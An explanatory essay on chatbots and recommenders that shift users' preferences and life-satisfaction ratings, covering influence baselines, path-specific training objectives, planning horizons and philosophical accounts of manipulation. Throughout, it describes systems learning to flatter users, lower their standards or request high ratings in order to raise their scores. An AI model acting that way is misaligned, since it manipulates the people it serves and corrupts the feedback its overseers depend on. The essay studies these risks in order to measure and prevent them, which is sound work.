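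Ignoring later answers doesn't stop a system from changing people either. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his original ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one. Once he is a poet, Derek hates the life and scores every step of it at −10.

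To avoid lock-in, the system could score a person's life by the standards they would have come to hold without it. If the aspiring nurse would have lost interest in nursing by the summer without any chatbot, her summer would be scored by the standards she would have held by then. But this rule fails for Derek too, because without the assistant he would have gone on dreaming of poetry without writing any, and would still have given a poet's life a high score. The rule also excludes any improvement in a person's judgement that would not have happened without the system.

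A stricter rule uses current scores but requires non-influence, meaning that a system must leave people's cognitive states as they would have been if it had done nothing. In most of the paper's examples, only a system that does nothing meets this requirement.

Choosing a privileged self, such as the person when calm and well informed, works if somebody can identify that self and say how it would answer. A company making that choice for its own product has an interest in choosing a self that likes the product. Even a good choice can go wrong, as it did for Derek, because giving a self what it wants may replace that self with a different one.

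The remaining option is to consider all the selves at once. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should be at least as good as doing nothing, as scored by every self the person could become. Among the systems that meet this condition, it should be one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may push Taylor either way.

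This rule suits survey ratings in one respect, because it compares the two outcomes separately for each self, so it doesn't matter if one self gives higher numbers than another. Its drawback is that any self can rule out an option, including selves that only manipulation could produce. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, which seems likely. They also argue that doing nothing always satisfies the rule, but this is true only of the requirement that no self is worse off. In Taylor's case, doing nothing fails the second requirement, because both alternatives are better for everyone.

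None of these rules can give different answers for Bob and Diana. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 while she is tired and at 100 once she has more energy. Every number is the same as Bob's, and so is the way each action changes her, so any formula that uses only this information must give the same answer for both. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but give Diana at least a gentle push.

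The model arguably leaves out relevant facts, such as that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could write down everything relevant for a system that deals with all sorts of people and topics. The problem is more immediate for an evaluator who has only ratings, because a series of 6, 5, 7, 7 could come from a user who has given up on nursing or from one who has taken up running.

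### What to compare the system with

This definition assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. In practice the evaluator has to choose a baseline, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose users of the companion chatbot lower their standards by 0.4 points over six months, while people without a chatbot lower theirs by 0.1, users of the previous version by 0.35 and clients of a human counsellor by 0.5. The chatbot's influence on standards is then 0.3 points relative to no chatbot, 0.05 points relative to the previous version and −0.1 points relative to a human counsellor.

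The most natural baseline is a world without the system, which a control group can approximate. But people without the chatbot will spend that time on something else, possibly a rival chatbot. If both chatbots push people in the same direction, the comparison will show little influence from either. Taking a chatbot away from existing users, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants, is a slightly different test because those users may keep the standards they picked up from it.

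For a recommender that fills a feed, doing nothing is even harder to define, because the feed has to show something. In another of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and clickbait as the influence. They chose news because they expect a feed ranked by users' votes to show it, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If they had made clickbait the default, a switch to ordinary news would have counted as the influence instead.

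Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier used a recommender that picks items at random for comparison. It was a practical substitute for what they ideally wanted to know, which was how people's preferences would develop if they could see and take in everything on offer. They called the changes under random selection "natural preference shifts". These are one example of safe shifts, their term for changes that a designer trusts enough to use as a reference. A recommender that moves people far from the safe shifts deserves a closer look, though it isn't necessarily harmful.

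In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences towards a single point. The researchers then trained another recommender to choose items that users would also have valued under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed without the recommender.

| Value of the items users chose, judged by | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three |
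|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got about 30% less engagement but did much better on the other two measures, as expected, since the researchers trained it on them. They also designed the simulation to reward changing people's preferences, and they acknowledge that real users may behave differently. So the experiment shows that a designer can build this kind of baseline into training, but not that random content is a good baseline for people.

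A random selection may not be a good baseline, because it reflects whatever is on the platform. If half of the videos were about conspiracy theories, showing users a steady stream of them would count as natural. A chatbot has no real equivalent, because random replies would drive users away.

A company can most easily use the previous version of its product as the baseline, by giving each version to half of its users. But this measures only what changed between the two versions. If each of twenty updates lowers users' standards by 0.05 points, the total is a full point, yet no single comparison shows more than 0.05. Keeping a small group on the oldest version would reveal the drift since then, but not any influence that version already had.

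A human helper is a more permissive baseline, allowing ordinary kinds of influence but ruling out unusually strong ones. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, who is supposed to change how students think. For a companion chatbot, it might be a friend or a counsellor. However, the same influence per person may be less acceptable from a popular chatbot, which could give millions of people the same small push, than from a counsellor, whose odd ideas reach a limited number of clients.

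Kanwal and Tran also object to baselines without intervention when someone's life is already going badly, giving addiction as an example. If a man's drinking gets steadily worse without help, that decline is the baseline. By that standard, a chatbot that talks him into treatment has influenced him, while one that chats pleasantly as he drinks may not have.

### A chatbot whose purpose is to change people

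A therapy chatbot is a hard test for any of these definitions because it has failed if its users' cognitive states are the same as they would have been without it. Heinz and colleagues found that depression symptoms fell much further among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, that difference is strong evidence of influence, with the waiting list as the baseline. The comparison is needed to tell whether the treatment did anything, but it would make no sense to require the difference to be zero.

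Carroll and colleagues describe a patient, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that relies on his initial scores may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later. If it relies on his final scores, it can succeed by helping him recover or by convincing him that there was never anything wrong. The scores he would have given without the chatbot are no better a guide if he would have stayed unwell. If the chatbot has to satisfy every version of Charlie, it can treat him only if the unwell Charlie also prefers treatment to being left alone.

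The unwell Charlie may well want to change, since people often go to therapy for that reason. Such a wish is a meta-preference, meaning a preference about one's own future preferences. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent these wishes only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that people can score the move from one cognitive state to another. Charlie could then welcome becoming less anxious and reject becoming indifferent to his family. This looks like an improvement for therapy, but it lets the earlier self decide which changes are allowed, which brings back some of the risk of lock-in.

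Kanwal and Tran instead limit how far a system may move people's preferences. They cap the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the chosen baseline, both at each step and in total over time. This replaces a yes-or-no test with a limit on the amount of influence, which lets a therapy chatbot do some good. But they don't say how large the caps should be, how to measure the distance or which baseline to use, and they present the scheme as a starting point for further work.

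The scheme also compares only expected preferences, which are averages, so it can miss influence that the original definition would detect. If a system is equally likely to raise or lower a person's standards by one point, the average doesn't change and the measured distance is zero. A recommender that pushes people to opposite extremes could pass for the same reason. Comparing the full distributions would detect this influence.

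Another of their conditions is more helpful with Bob and Diana. They require that a system should not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would rule out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it would let Diana's trainer continue if it told her the truth about exercise. The condition would help with the user who gave up on nursing only if the chatbot had misled her about something like the job or her chances of getting in. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements from the condition, and whether an ambition is worth the trouble isn't a purely factual question either.

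## Removing the incentive to influence the answer

Requiring a system to leave people as they would have been without it rules out therapy along with manipulation. A weaker requirement allows the system to change people as long as the change doesn't raise its score. A doctor on a fixed salary is in roughly this position, because she may persuade patients to take a drug but earns no more when they agree. A doctor who gets a commission on each prescription has a reason to persuade even patients who don't need the drug.

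Suppose the companion chatbot can spend a month either helping a user or flattering her. Practical help, such as finding her a choir to join, improves her circumstances and adds 0.3 points to her life satisfaction rating. Flattery gives her the confidence to phone an old friend, which also improves her circumstances and adds 0.1. It also persuades her that her life is as good as anyone could expect, which adds 0.6 by lowering the standards she judges it by. Flattery adds 0.7 in total, so a developer who trains the chatbot on her rating will end up with one that flatters.

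### Finding the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, showed how to look for such incentives using a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what causes what. The diagram for the chatbot has four labels: the chatbot's action, the user's circumstances, her standards, and her rating, which is the score. Arrows run from the action to her circumstances and her standards, and from each of those to the rating.

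The chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on her standards if changing them is a way to raise the score. To test for one, take the action with the highest expected score and keep everything about it the same, except that the user has the standards she would have had under some other action. If the expected score changes, the incentive exists:

*E[score | best action, standards as under another action] ≠ E[score | best action]*

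If several actions tie for best, this must hold for all of them. In the example, flattery is the best action, with a score of 0.7. If the chatbot flattered her but her standards were what they would have been with practical help, the score would be 0.1. So the chatbot has an incentive to control her standards.

The causal diagram alone is often enough to rule out an incentive. An incentive to control something is possible only if arrows lead from the action to that thing and from that thing to the score. A user's childhood may affect how she rates her life, but no arrow leads to it from the chatbot's actions. If flattery made her talk faster without affecting her rating, the faster speech would only be a side effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that the same test applies to intention. For example, a man who burns down his garage for the insurance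 money doesn't intend to destroy the car that burns with it.

Everitt and colleagues proved that some choice of numbers creates an incentive if and only if such a path exists. But the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and it is only as accurate as the designer's knowledge of what causes what.

One example is a recommender rewarded for clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender can gain by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. One proposed solution is to reward it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender then gains nothing by changing her opinions, but is still rewarded for showing posts she would have liked anyway. For this to work, the model must predict what she would click on if earlier posts had not changed her.

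A separate reward model does not remove the incentive if it learned from ratings the system could influence, which is easy to miss. In Meta's trial with hearts, the reward came from a separate model that had learned from hearts people gave after reading the replies, so its predictions already included any effect a reply had on readers' willingness to give one.

### Scoring with the user's standards held still

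Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this idea into a general method. The designer chooses a part of the situation to protect, here the user's standards, and a default action, such as doing nothing. The path-specific objective then scores each action as if the protected part had developed as it would under the default:

*path-specific score of an action = expected rating if the chatbot takes that action, but the user's standards are as they would be under the default action*

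| | Gain through circumstances | Gain through standards | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Flattery | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Practical help now scores higher than flattery, at 0.3 compared with 0.1. If the chatbot flattered the user, her rating would still rise by 0.7, but 0.6 of that increase would not count in training.

The method removes the incentive to change the protected part, without penalising changes or trying to prevent them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the robot can push into the river. With ordinary training, the robot pushes them in and collects 10 points. With a path-specific score, it plans as if the person will stay where they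 are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. Similarly, a chatbot trained this way could adapt to a user who lowered her standards after talking to her mother, but would earn nothing for lowering them itself.

The designer also has to estimate how the protected part would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways:

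- Simulate what would happen if the system followed some trustworthy policy. They consider this the most principled option, but it needs a good simulation.
- Use a rule for how the protected part normally changes.
- Freeze it at its present value, which is reasonable if it is unlikely to change much.

All three require choosing a baseline, which raises the difficulties discussed in the previous section. The estimate must also not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. Suppose a company surveys its users' standards every month, treats the latest result as the default, and uses it to score the messages its chatbot sent in earlier months. Messages that lowered users' standards would then score higher, which would restore the incentive to influence users' answers.

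Carroll and colleagues compare the method to judging a person's life by the standards that person would have come to hold anyway. The method therefore has the same weaknesses as that rule, which the case of Derek the poet illustrates.

### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call delicate states, which are both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle if it is hard to say what the system should aim for. People may disagree about which values of the state are better, the law may forbid anyone to steer it, or designers may want to leave it alone because someone else uses it to measure performance. A state is manipulable if deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm.

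People's standards for judging their lives seem to be delicate in this sense. Nobody can say how demanding those standards should be, and a chatbot with an incentive to lower them might well succeed.

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the protected state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

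In their own experiment, users' preferences weren't stable, so path-specific scoring slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. They simulated recommenders serving ten types of user with ten types of article. Users who clicked on their recommendations came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Path-specific scoring didn't reduce accuracy much, and it added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeatedly showing people the same topics.

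The same thing can happen with help and flattery if the chatbot can do both. If their effects add up, help combined with flattery has a path-specific score of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for help alone. The chatbot will therefore flatter the user, and her standards will soften just as much as if it had been trying to soften them. Even if flattery had no effect on her circumstances, both options would score 0.3, and the training would give the chatbot no reason to avoid flattery.

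There is some evidence that people's standards are not very stable around chatbots. In the three-week sycophancy trial, flattery probably raised people's expectations of their friends, although nobody had rewarded the chatbot for raising them. Users of a companion chatbot may also spend hours alone with it, without the competing influences that might keep political beliefs stable.

This is the main reason Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an incentive to influence. They count any case in which every best policy changes people's cognitive states, whether the change helps the score or is only a side effect. That seems the better test for an evaluator who wants to know whether users' answers can still be compared with their earlier ones. The concept of an instrumental control incentive is more useful to a designer deciding what to reward.

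### Which part of the mind to protect

Wellbeing is a hard case for path-specific scoring because it is partly a mental state. If the developer protects the user's whole cognitive state, the chatbot gets no credit for comforting her. Taken literally, this rule would also give it no credit for the choir, because new friends can affect her rating only if she knows she has them, and that knowledge is a change in her beliefs.

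The developer could protect only her standards, or both her standards and her mood. The table adds two more actions the chatbot might take, again with invented numbers.

| | Through circumstances | Through mood | Through standards | Ordinary score | Score with standards protected | Score with standards and mood protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
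| Flattery | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Therapy for perfectionism | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Protecting only standards gives sensible results for the first three. But it denies therapy for perfectionism most of its credit, because the treatment is meant to soften standards. The diagram has the same arrow for a perfectionist who learns to accept an ordinary life as for a user whose chatbot has talked her out of wanting more. A developer could make an exception for therapy, but would then have to say which changes in standards are good, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is ethically complicated.

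The developer also can't observe the middle columns. After a month of flattery, the developer sees only that the user's rating rose by 0.7, though 0.6 of that came from a change in her standards. If an analyst mistook a third of that 0.6 for a better mood, flattery would score 0.3 and tie with practical help.

The then-test and anchoring vignettes could help estimate the split, but training on a score that uses them creates new incentives. Suppose the company rewards the chatbot for the user's July rating minus her July re-rating of January. This adds a path to the drawing, from the chatbot's action through her memory of January to the score. The chatbot can then raise its score by making her remember January as worse than it was. If the company subtracts a vignette rating instead, the chatbot can raise its score by getting her to rate Maria's life more harshly.

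Even a perfect way of measuring standards would not be enough over several months. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. Suppose the user makes friends at the choir in February. By April they have made her life better, which should count towards the score, but they have also raised her expectations of friendship, which should not. To score April, the developer needs the rating she would give with her new friends but the standards of someone who never met them. No trial participant is in that position, because people who made the friends also had their expectations raised.

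A simulation can get around this because a programmer can set a simulated user's friends and standards separately, but simulating a companion chatbot would require users with realistic friendships, standards and moods. Extra assumptions about how the causes are related can also help. Even an inaccurate estimate of the default removes the incentive, as long as the default used doesn't depend on the chatbot's actions.

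### Shorter planning horizons

A simpler idea is to limit the system's planning horizon, which is the number of steps over which it tries to maximise its total score. A chatbot whose horizon is one conversation can't gain by lowering a user's standards tonight to get higher ratings next month.

Carroll and colleagues see some merit in a short horizon. Some kinds of influence take more steps than it allows, so the system can't carry them out in training. Others lower the reward at first, as when ordinary Bob objected to the conspiracy theories, and a short horizon ends before they raise it.

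They also prove that influence becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon in a simple class of cases, where the person has two possible cognitive states, the system's actions have predictable effects, and the person cannot return from the second state to the first. This holds whenever the system can get a higher long-run average score by moving the person into the second state than it ever could by leaving them in the first. The advantage can be however small, because the initial loss is limited while the gains keep adding up. For example, influence that loses 5 points of ratings and then adds 0.1 points a week has made up the loss after 50 weeks.

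The theorem doesn't show that short horizons are safe, and Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample. Clickbait earns a click immediately but later reduces users' trust in the recommender. A recommender optimized only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one optimized over a longer horizon will account for the lost trust and avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn to make people addicted, which takes time and is rewarded later.

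There also isn't always a single point at which influence starts or stops being worthwhile. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third, and one point less at each step after that.

| Horizon in steps | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
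| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the answer is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and worse for all others. A developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to make the system safer would therefore give it an incentive to influence the answer.

For the companion chatbot, a short horizon would probably strengthen the incentive to flatter, because practical help takes time to work. Suppose the choir makes no difference to the user's rating for a month, while flattery lowers her standards the same evening. With a horizon of one conversation, help scores 0 and flattery scores 0.6, so flattery's lead grows from 0.4 to 0.6.

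The user's own foresight may also matter. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose clicks don't always reflect what she really wants, and a recommender that learns from them. She can steer it towards better recommendations by passing up some tempting ones now. In the model, this is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. If she doesn't, the recommender ends up steering her. A company might therefore help users by making it easier for them to steer the recommender, whatever horizon it trains its system with.

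### Use in real systems

A limited search found no deployed chatbot or recommender trained with a path-specific objective, and no work from 2025 or 2026 that applied one to wellbeing. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so some may have tried it. If none have, the difficulty of observing people's standards and simulating their lives would be enough to explain why.

*CTRL-Rec* (2025) instead gives users more direct control over a recommender. They can type requests such as "I want to see posts that are funny and witty but not mean", which the recommender weighs alongside the usual predictions of engagement. Its developers tested it on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Such requests should help users whose clicks don't match what they want. But a recommender can also influence what people ask for, so if a company trained one to satisfy its users' requests over many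 months, the recommender could do better by steering users toward requests that are easier to satisfy.

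## Telling predictable influence from manipulation

Any useful chatbot changes people in ways its developer can foresee. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of software that chooses the order in which students do maths exercises. It does its job by changing what students believe. Someone might also ask a recommender to get them more interested in maths. If foreseeable influence were always manipulation, both systems would be manipulative.

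Influence can be manipulative even when nobody foresaw it. A company may not know that its companion chatbot makes users feel guilty about giving low ratings. So knowing whether anyone predicted an effect doesn't help much in judging whether it was legitimate.

The legitimacy of an influence also doesn't determine whether a rating is still a good measure. A therapist may have excellent reasons for changing a client's standards, but the client's ratings before and after therapy will still be on different scales. A user who types a 9 because the chatbot openly asked for one may not have been wronged, but her rating provides almost no information about her life.

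### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning leaves out most ordinary manipulation. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip or an exaggerated sales pitch has still thought about what to do. The definition would fit subliminal advertising if it worked the way people imagine, with a hidden message making someone buy a drink without thinking about whether they wanted it. Widening the definition to cover any influence that isn't purely rational would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking or dressing up for a job interview.

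The philosopher Massimo Renzo replies that manipulators exploit people's reasoning rather than bypass it, so that people respond badly to the reasons they have. That seems closer to the truth, though it leaves open which reasons matter. For example, a user rating her life might have a reason to type 6, because her life is a 6, and a reason to type 8, because she wants to be kind to the chatbot.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to get someone into a faulty mental state. That state can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or a focus on something less relevant to the choice. This covers lies, undeserved guilt, and the car salesman who keeps talking about the paintwork. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this kind of view, which treats manipulation as trickery, the most influential account, but rejects it.

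Nagging is a common counterexample to the view that manipulation requires trickery. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times doesn't trick anybody. Noggle's more recent reply is that a parent who gives in still makes a mistake, by acting against their own better judgement. But pressure may not always lead to a mistake. A user who rates their wellbeing a 9 to stop the chatbot asking may have sensibly decided that the number isn't worth arguing about.

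Supporters of the trickery view also disagree about whether a mental state must be faulty by the manipulator's own standards or faulty in fact. On the first version, a chatbot that has no view about how content people should be can't manipulate them into being too content. On the second, an evaluator has to know how content a person ought to be, which is roughly what the survey was meant to measure.

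*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision-making. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The definition suits software well, because users can rarely see why a feed shows them one post and not another. It fits nagging and guilt trips less well, because people usually notice them. A defender could say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a nagging teenager's intention is obvious too.

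In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that manipulation can be open and defines it as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and uses a method without caring whether it shows them a reason to do so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that the word "careless" misled readers into picturing lazy people, when manipulators often plan in great detail. He now calls his account the indifference view.

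A chatbot might tell a user that her week sounds better than the last one because she saw friends twice. If it says this because it's true and relevant, it gives her a reason to rate her life higher. If it would have said something cheerful however her week had gone, then on Klenk's view it is manipulating her, even though the remark is true.

This definition may be too broad. It counts a man who tells jokes to cheer up a friend as manipulating her, because he wants her to feel better and doesn't care whether the jokes give her a reason to. One reply is to accept this and deny that manipulation is usually bad. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues something similar about the small non-rational influences that make social life easier. But on that view, a company that learns its chatbot is manipulative still doesn't know whether to change it.

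### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems could use. They find problems with all four and don't settle on a single definition.

The maths software has an incentive to influence students, so an incentive isn't enough for manipulation. It isn't necessary either, because an untrained system producing random output could manipulate someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues reply that incentives matter in practice whether or not they belong in the definition. They expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn.

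Intent is harder to attribute to software than to people. One proposal is to count a system as intending an effect if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. For example, a chatbot that switches from compliments to guilt once compliments stop raising ratings looks as if it is pursuing higher ratings. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and making it a requirement for manipulation might excuse a system that had learned harmful behaviour without any plan. For manipulation between humans, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

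If the definition of manipulation ignored intent, a system that did something manipulative once, by accident, would count as a manipulator. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests a middle course, which is to ask whether the influence was accidental. If a company keeps a chatbot's habit because it raises ratings, the habit's effect on users is not accidental, even if nobody at the company knows about it.

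Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. Guilt trips are hard to classify this way. A user may know that the chatbot is making her feel guilty, resent it, and type a 9 anyway. She didn't agree, but it would be odd to say the chatbot coerced her when she could have typed a 6. Perhaps she was unaware of something else, such as that the company had trained the chatbot on ratings. Carroll and colleagues admit that it's unclear which facts people have to be unaware of. Asking users whether they noticed the influence may not help much, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

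The usual objection to requiring that manipulation be harmful is that people sometimes manipulate someone for that person's own good. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. A natural reply is that the friend was right on balance but should have found a more honest way if there was one. The requirement is also hard to apply in a wellbeing evaluation, because one of the main ways to find out whether influence left someone worse off is to ask how their life is going, and the system may have influenced their answer.

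### When a sincere answer may not count

People can also give a sincere answer that is a poor guide to their lives even when nobody has tried to influence them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called it an adaptive preference when people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen used a similar idea to criticise policies based on reported satisfaction. He argued that people who are very poor or badly treated often learn to expect little and enjoy small comforts, so their answers make their situation look better than it is. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he described a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers rated their health as poor or indifferent, while almost none of the widows did,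 though widows were among the most deprived people in India.

Elster didn't think all lowered ambitions were suspect, since people can also change their wants deliberately. As a rough sign, he suggested that people who do so tend to see more value in what they have, while people with sour grapes run down what they can't get. The user who gave up on nursing did so after her chatbot told her the ambition wasn't worth the trouble. By Elster's sign, a chatbot that helped her enjoy her present job would have done better. But her preference isn't quite an adaptive one, because she could still have applied for nursing courses and gave up only after the chatbot talked her out of it.

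L. W. Sumner's theory in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) covers both kinds of case. He argued that being satisfied with one's life amounts to wellbeing only if the satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if learning more about one's circumstances wouldn't change it, and autonomous if one's standards don't come from something like indoctrination or manipulation. Suppose the chatbot falsely told the aspiring nurse that most nurses quit within a year. If learning the truth would lower her rating from 7 to 5, the satisfaction she reported as a 7 wasn't informed.

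Parents, friends and advertisers all shape what people expect from life, so an evaluator who insisted on standards free of such influence would have to discard every answer. Sumner would instead accept what people say about their own lives unless there is a reason to doubt it. If a chatbot has spent six months talking to a user about her ambitions, and its developer gains from high ratings, that seems like a reason to look more closely at her answers.

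Another objection is that the condition is circular, because an evaluator can't know whether an answer is autonomous without knowing whether manipulation produced it. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation undermines autonomy. Susser and colleagues say it does, while *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If the second view is right, an answer produced by manipulation could meet Sumner's condition.

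Discounting people's answers can also be disrespectful. Disabled people often rate their lives higher than others expect, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued against writing off such answers as adaptive preferences. Writing them off requires assuming that these people's lives are worse than they say. This seems right, and it applies equally to patients whose standards change during an illness. A lower standard isn't enough to discredit an answer, and the evaluator also needs some evidence about how it came to be lower.

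Sumner's condition also makes more sense for life satisfaction than for affect. If a man is cheerful because someone lied to him, his report that he is cheerful is still correct. But the lie casts doubt on his judgement that his life is going well.

### Five hard cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose each of the following raises somebody's life satisfaction rating by a point:

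- A therapist teaches a client who thinks one failed exam has ruined his life to check such thoughts against the evidence.
- A chatbot asks a user to list three things she's grateful for, and the survey question appears a minute later.
- A chatbot asks a user to give it a high rating.
- A chatbot persuades a user to want less from her life.
- A developer tests a hundred versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest ratings. The winning version often tells users that they are doing better than most people, and nobody planned this.

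| Case | Bypasses reason? | Faulty mental state? | Hidden? | Indifferent to reasons? | What the extra point means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | No | No, if the new view is accurate | No | No | He probably feels better, and his standard has changed too |
| Gratitude list | Partly | Perhaps, if it crowds out her problems | The reason for the timing is | Yes, if the timing is meant to raise ratings | She has good things in mind, probably not for long |
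| Request for a high rating | No | Only if the request misleads her | No | Yes | Almost nothing about her life |
| Wanting less | Depends on the method | Yes, if it misleads her | Its purpose may be | Yes, if it would discourage anyone | Her standard has fallen |
| Selected for high scores | Depends on the habit | Yes, if the remark is false | Probably, even from the developer | Yes, unless somebody checked | Unclear without further tests |

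The definitions give the same result for the therapist as long as he is honest. If he taught clients to believe flattering falsehoods, they would feel just as good, but his influence would count as manipulation on the trickery view.

The request for a high rating is the clearest example of how influence can harm a measurement without being manipulative. Three of the four definitions give little reason to call an honest request manipulation, although it might be if the chatbot kept asking. The request still harms the data more than the gratitude list does, because the list at least reminds users of real things in their lives.

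Ratings lack the details needed to answer most of these questions about the chatbot that persuades people to want less. Transcripts would help, and so would an experiment in which the chatbot talks to simulated users who all want to become nurses, some with excellent prospects and some with almost none. If it discourages both groups equally, its discouragement probably doesn't depend on whether they have good reasons to give up. If it encourages the users with excellent prospects and is frank with the others, it is doing what a good careers adviser does.

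The last case has no settled answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out variations of an app and keeps those that increase some behaviour. One could say that this is manipulation because manipulation needs no intention, that it isn't manipulation because nobody intended it, or that it is only similar to manipulation. One could also fault the designers for not taking enough care. This last option is practical for companies because they can act on it by reading what the winning version says before releasing it.

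### Disclosure, consent and endorsement

An evaluator can't wait for philosophers to agree, but can use three tests in the meantime. Each test works better on some of the five cases than on others.

The disclosure test asks whether an influence would still work if the person knew about it. The idea fits Alan Strudler's description of manipulation, as influence that works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. It's also fairly easy to run. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns the chatbot's users to three groups:

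| What users see before the question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 |
| The gratitude exercise | 7.0 |
| The gratitude exercise, and a note that it tends to raise answers | 6.6 |

The exercise adds 0.5 points when users don't know its effect and 0.1 when they do, so about four fifths of the effect depends on their not knowing. This may be an overestimate, because some users might give lower ratings to show that they weren't fooled. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore ran a similar test in 1983. People they telephoned on sunny days rated their lives higher than people they telephoned on rainy days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Later studies have mostly found much weaker effects of mood on such ratings.

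Therapy does well on this test because therapists usually explain what they are doing. But the open request for a high rating also does well, since there is nothing left to disclose. Harmless influence can fail the test, such as a joke that stops being funny once explained. The chatbot selected for high scores is difficult to test because the company can't disclose an effect it doesn't know about.

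One advantage of consent is that people can give it before the system has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking social media users how much time they would like to spend on the platform next month, and having the recommender take the answer into account. A companion chatbot could ask new users what they want to change about themselves. Someone who wants to be less self-critical has agreed to something like the therapist's methods, but not to giving up on nursing. Ticking a box that says the chatbot "may affect your outlook" would cover both, so it would be of little use to an evaluator.

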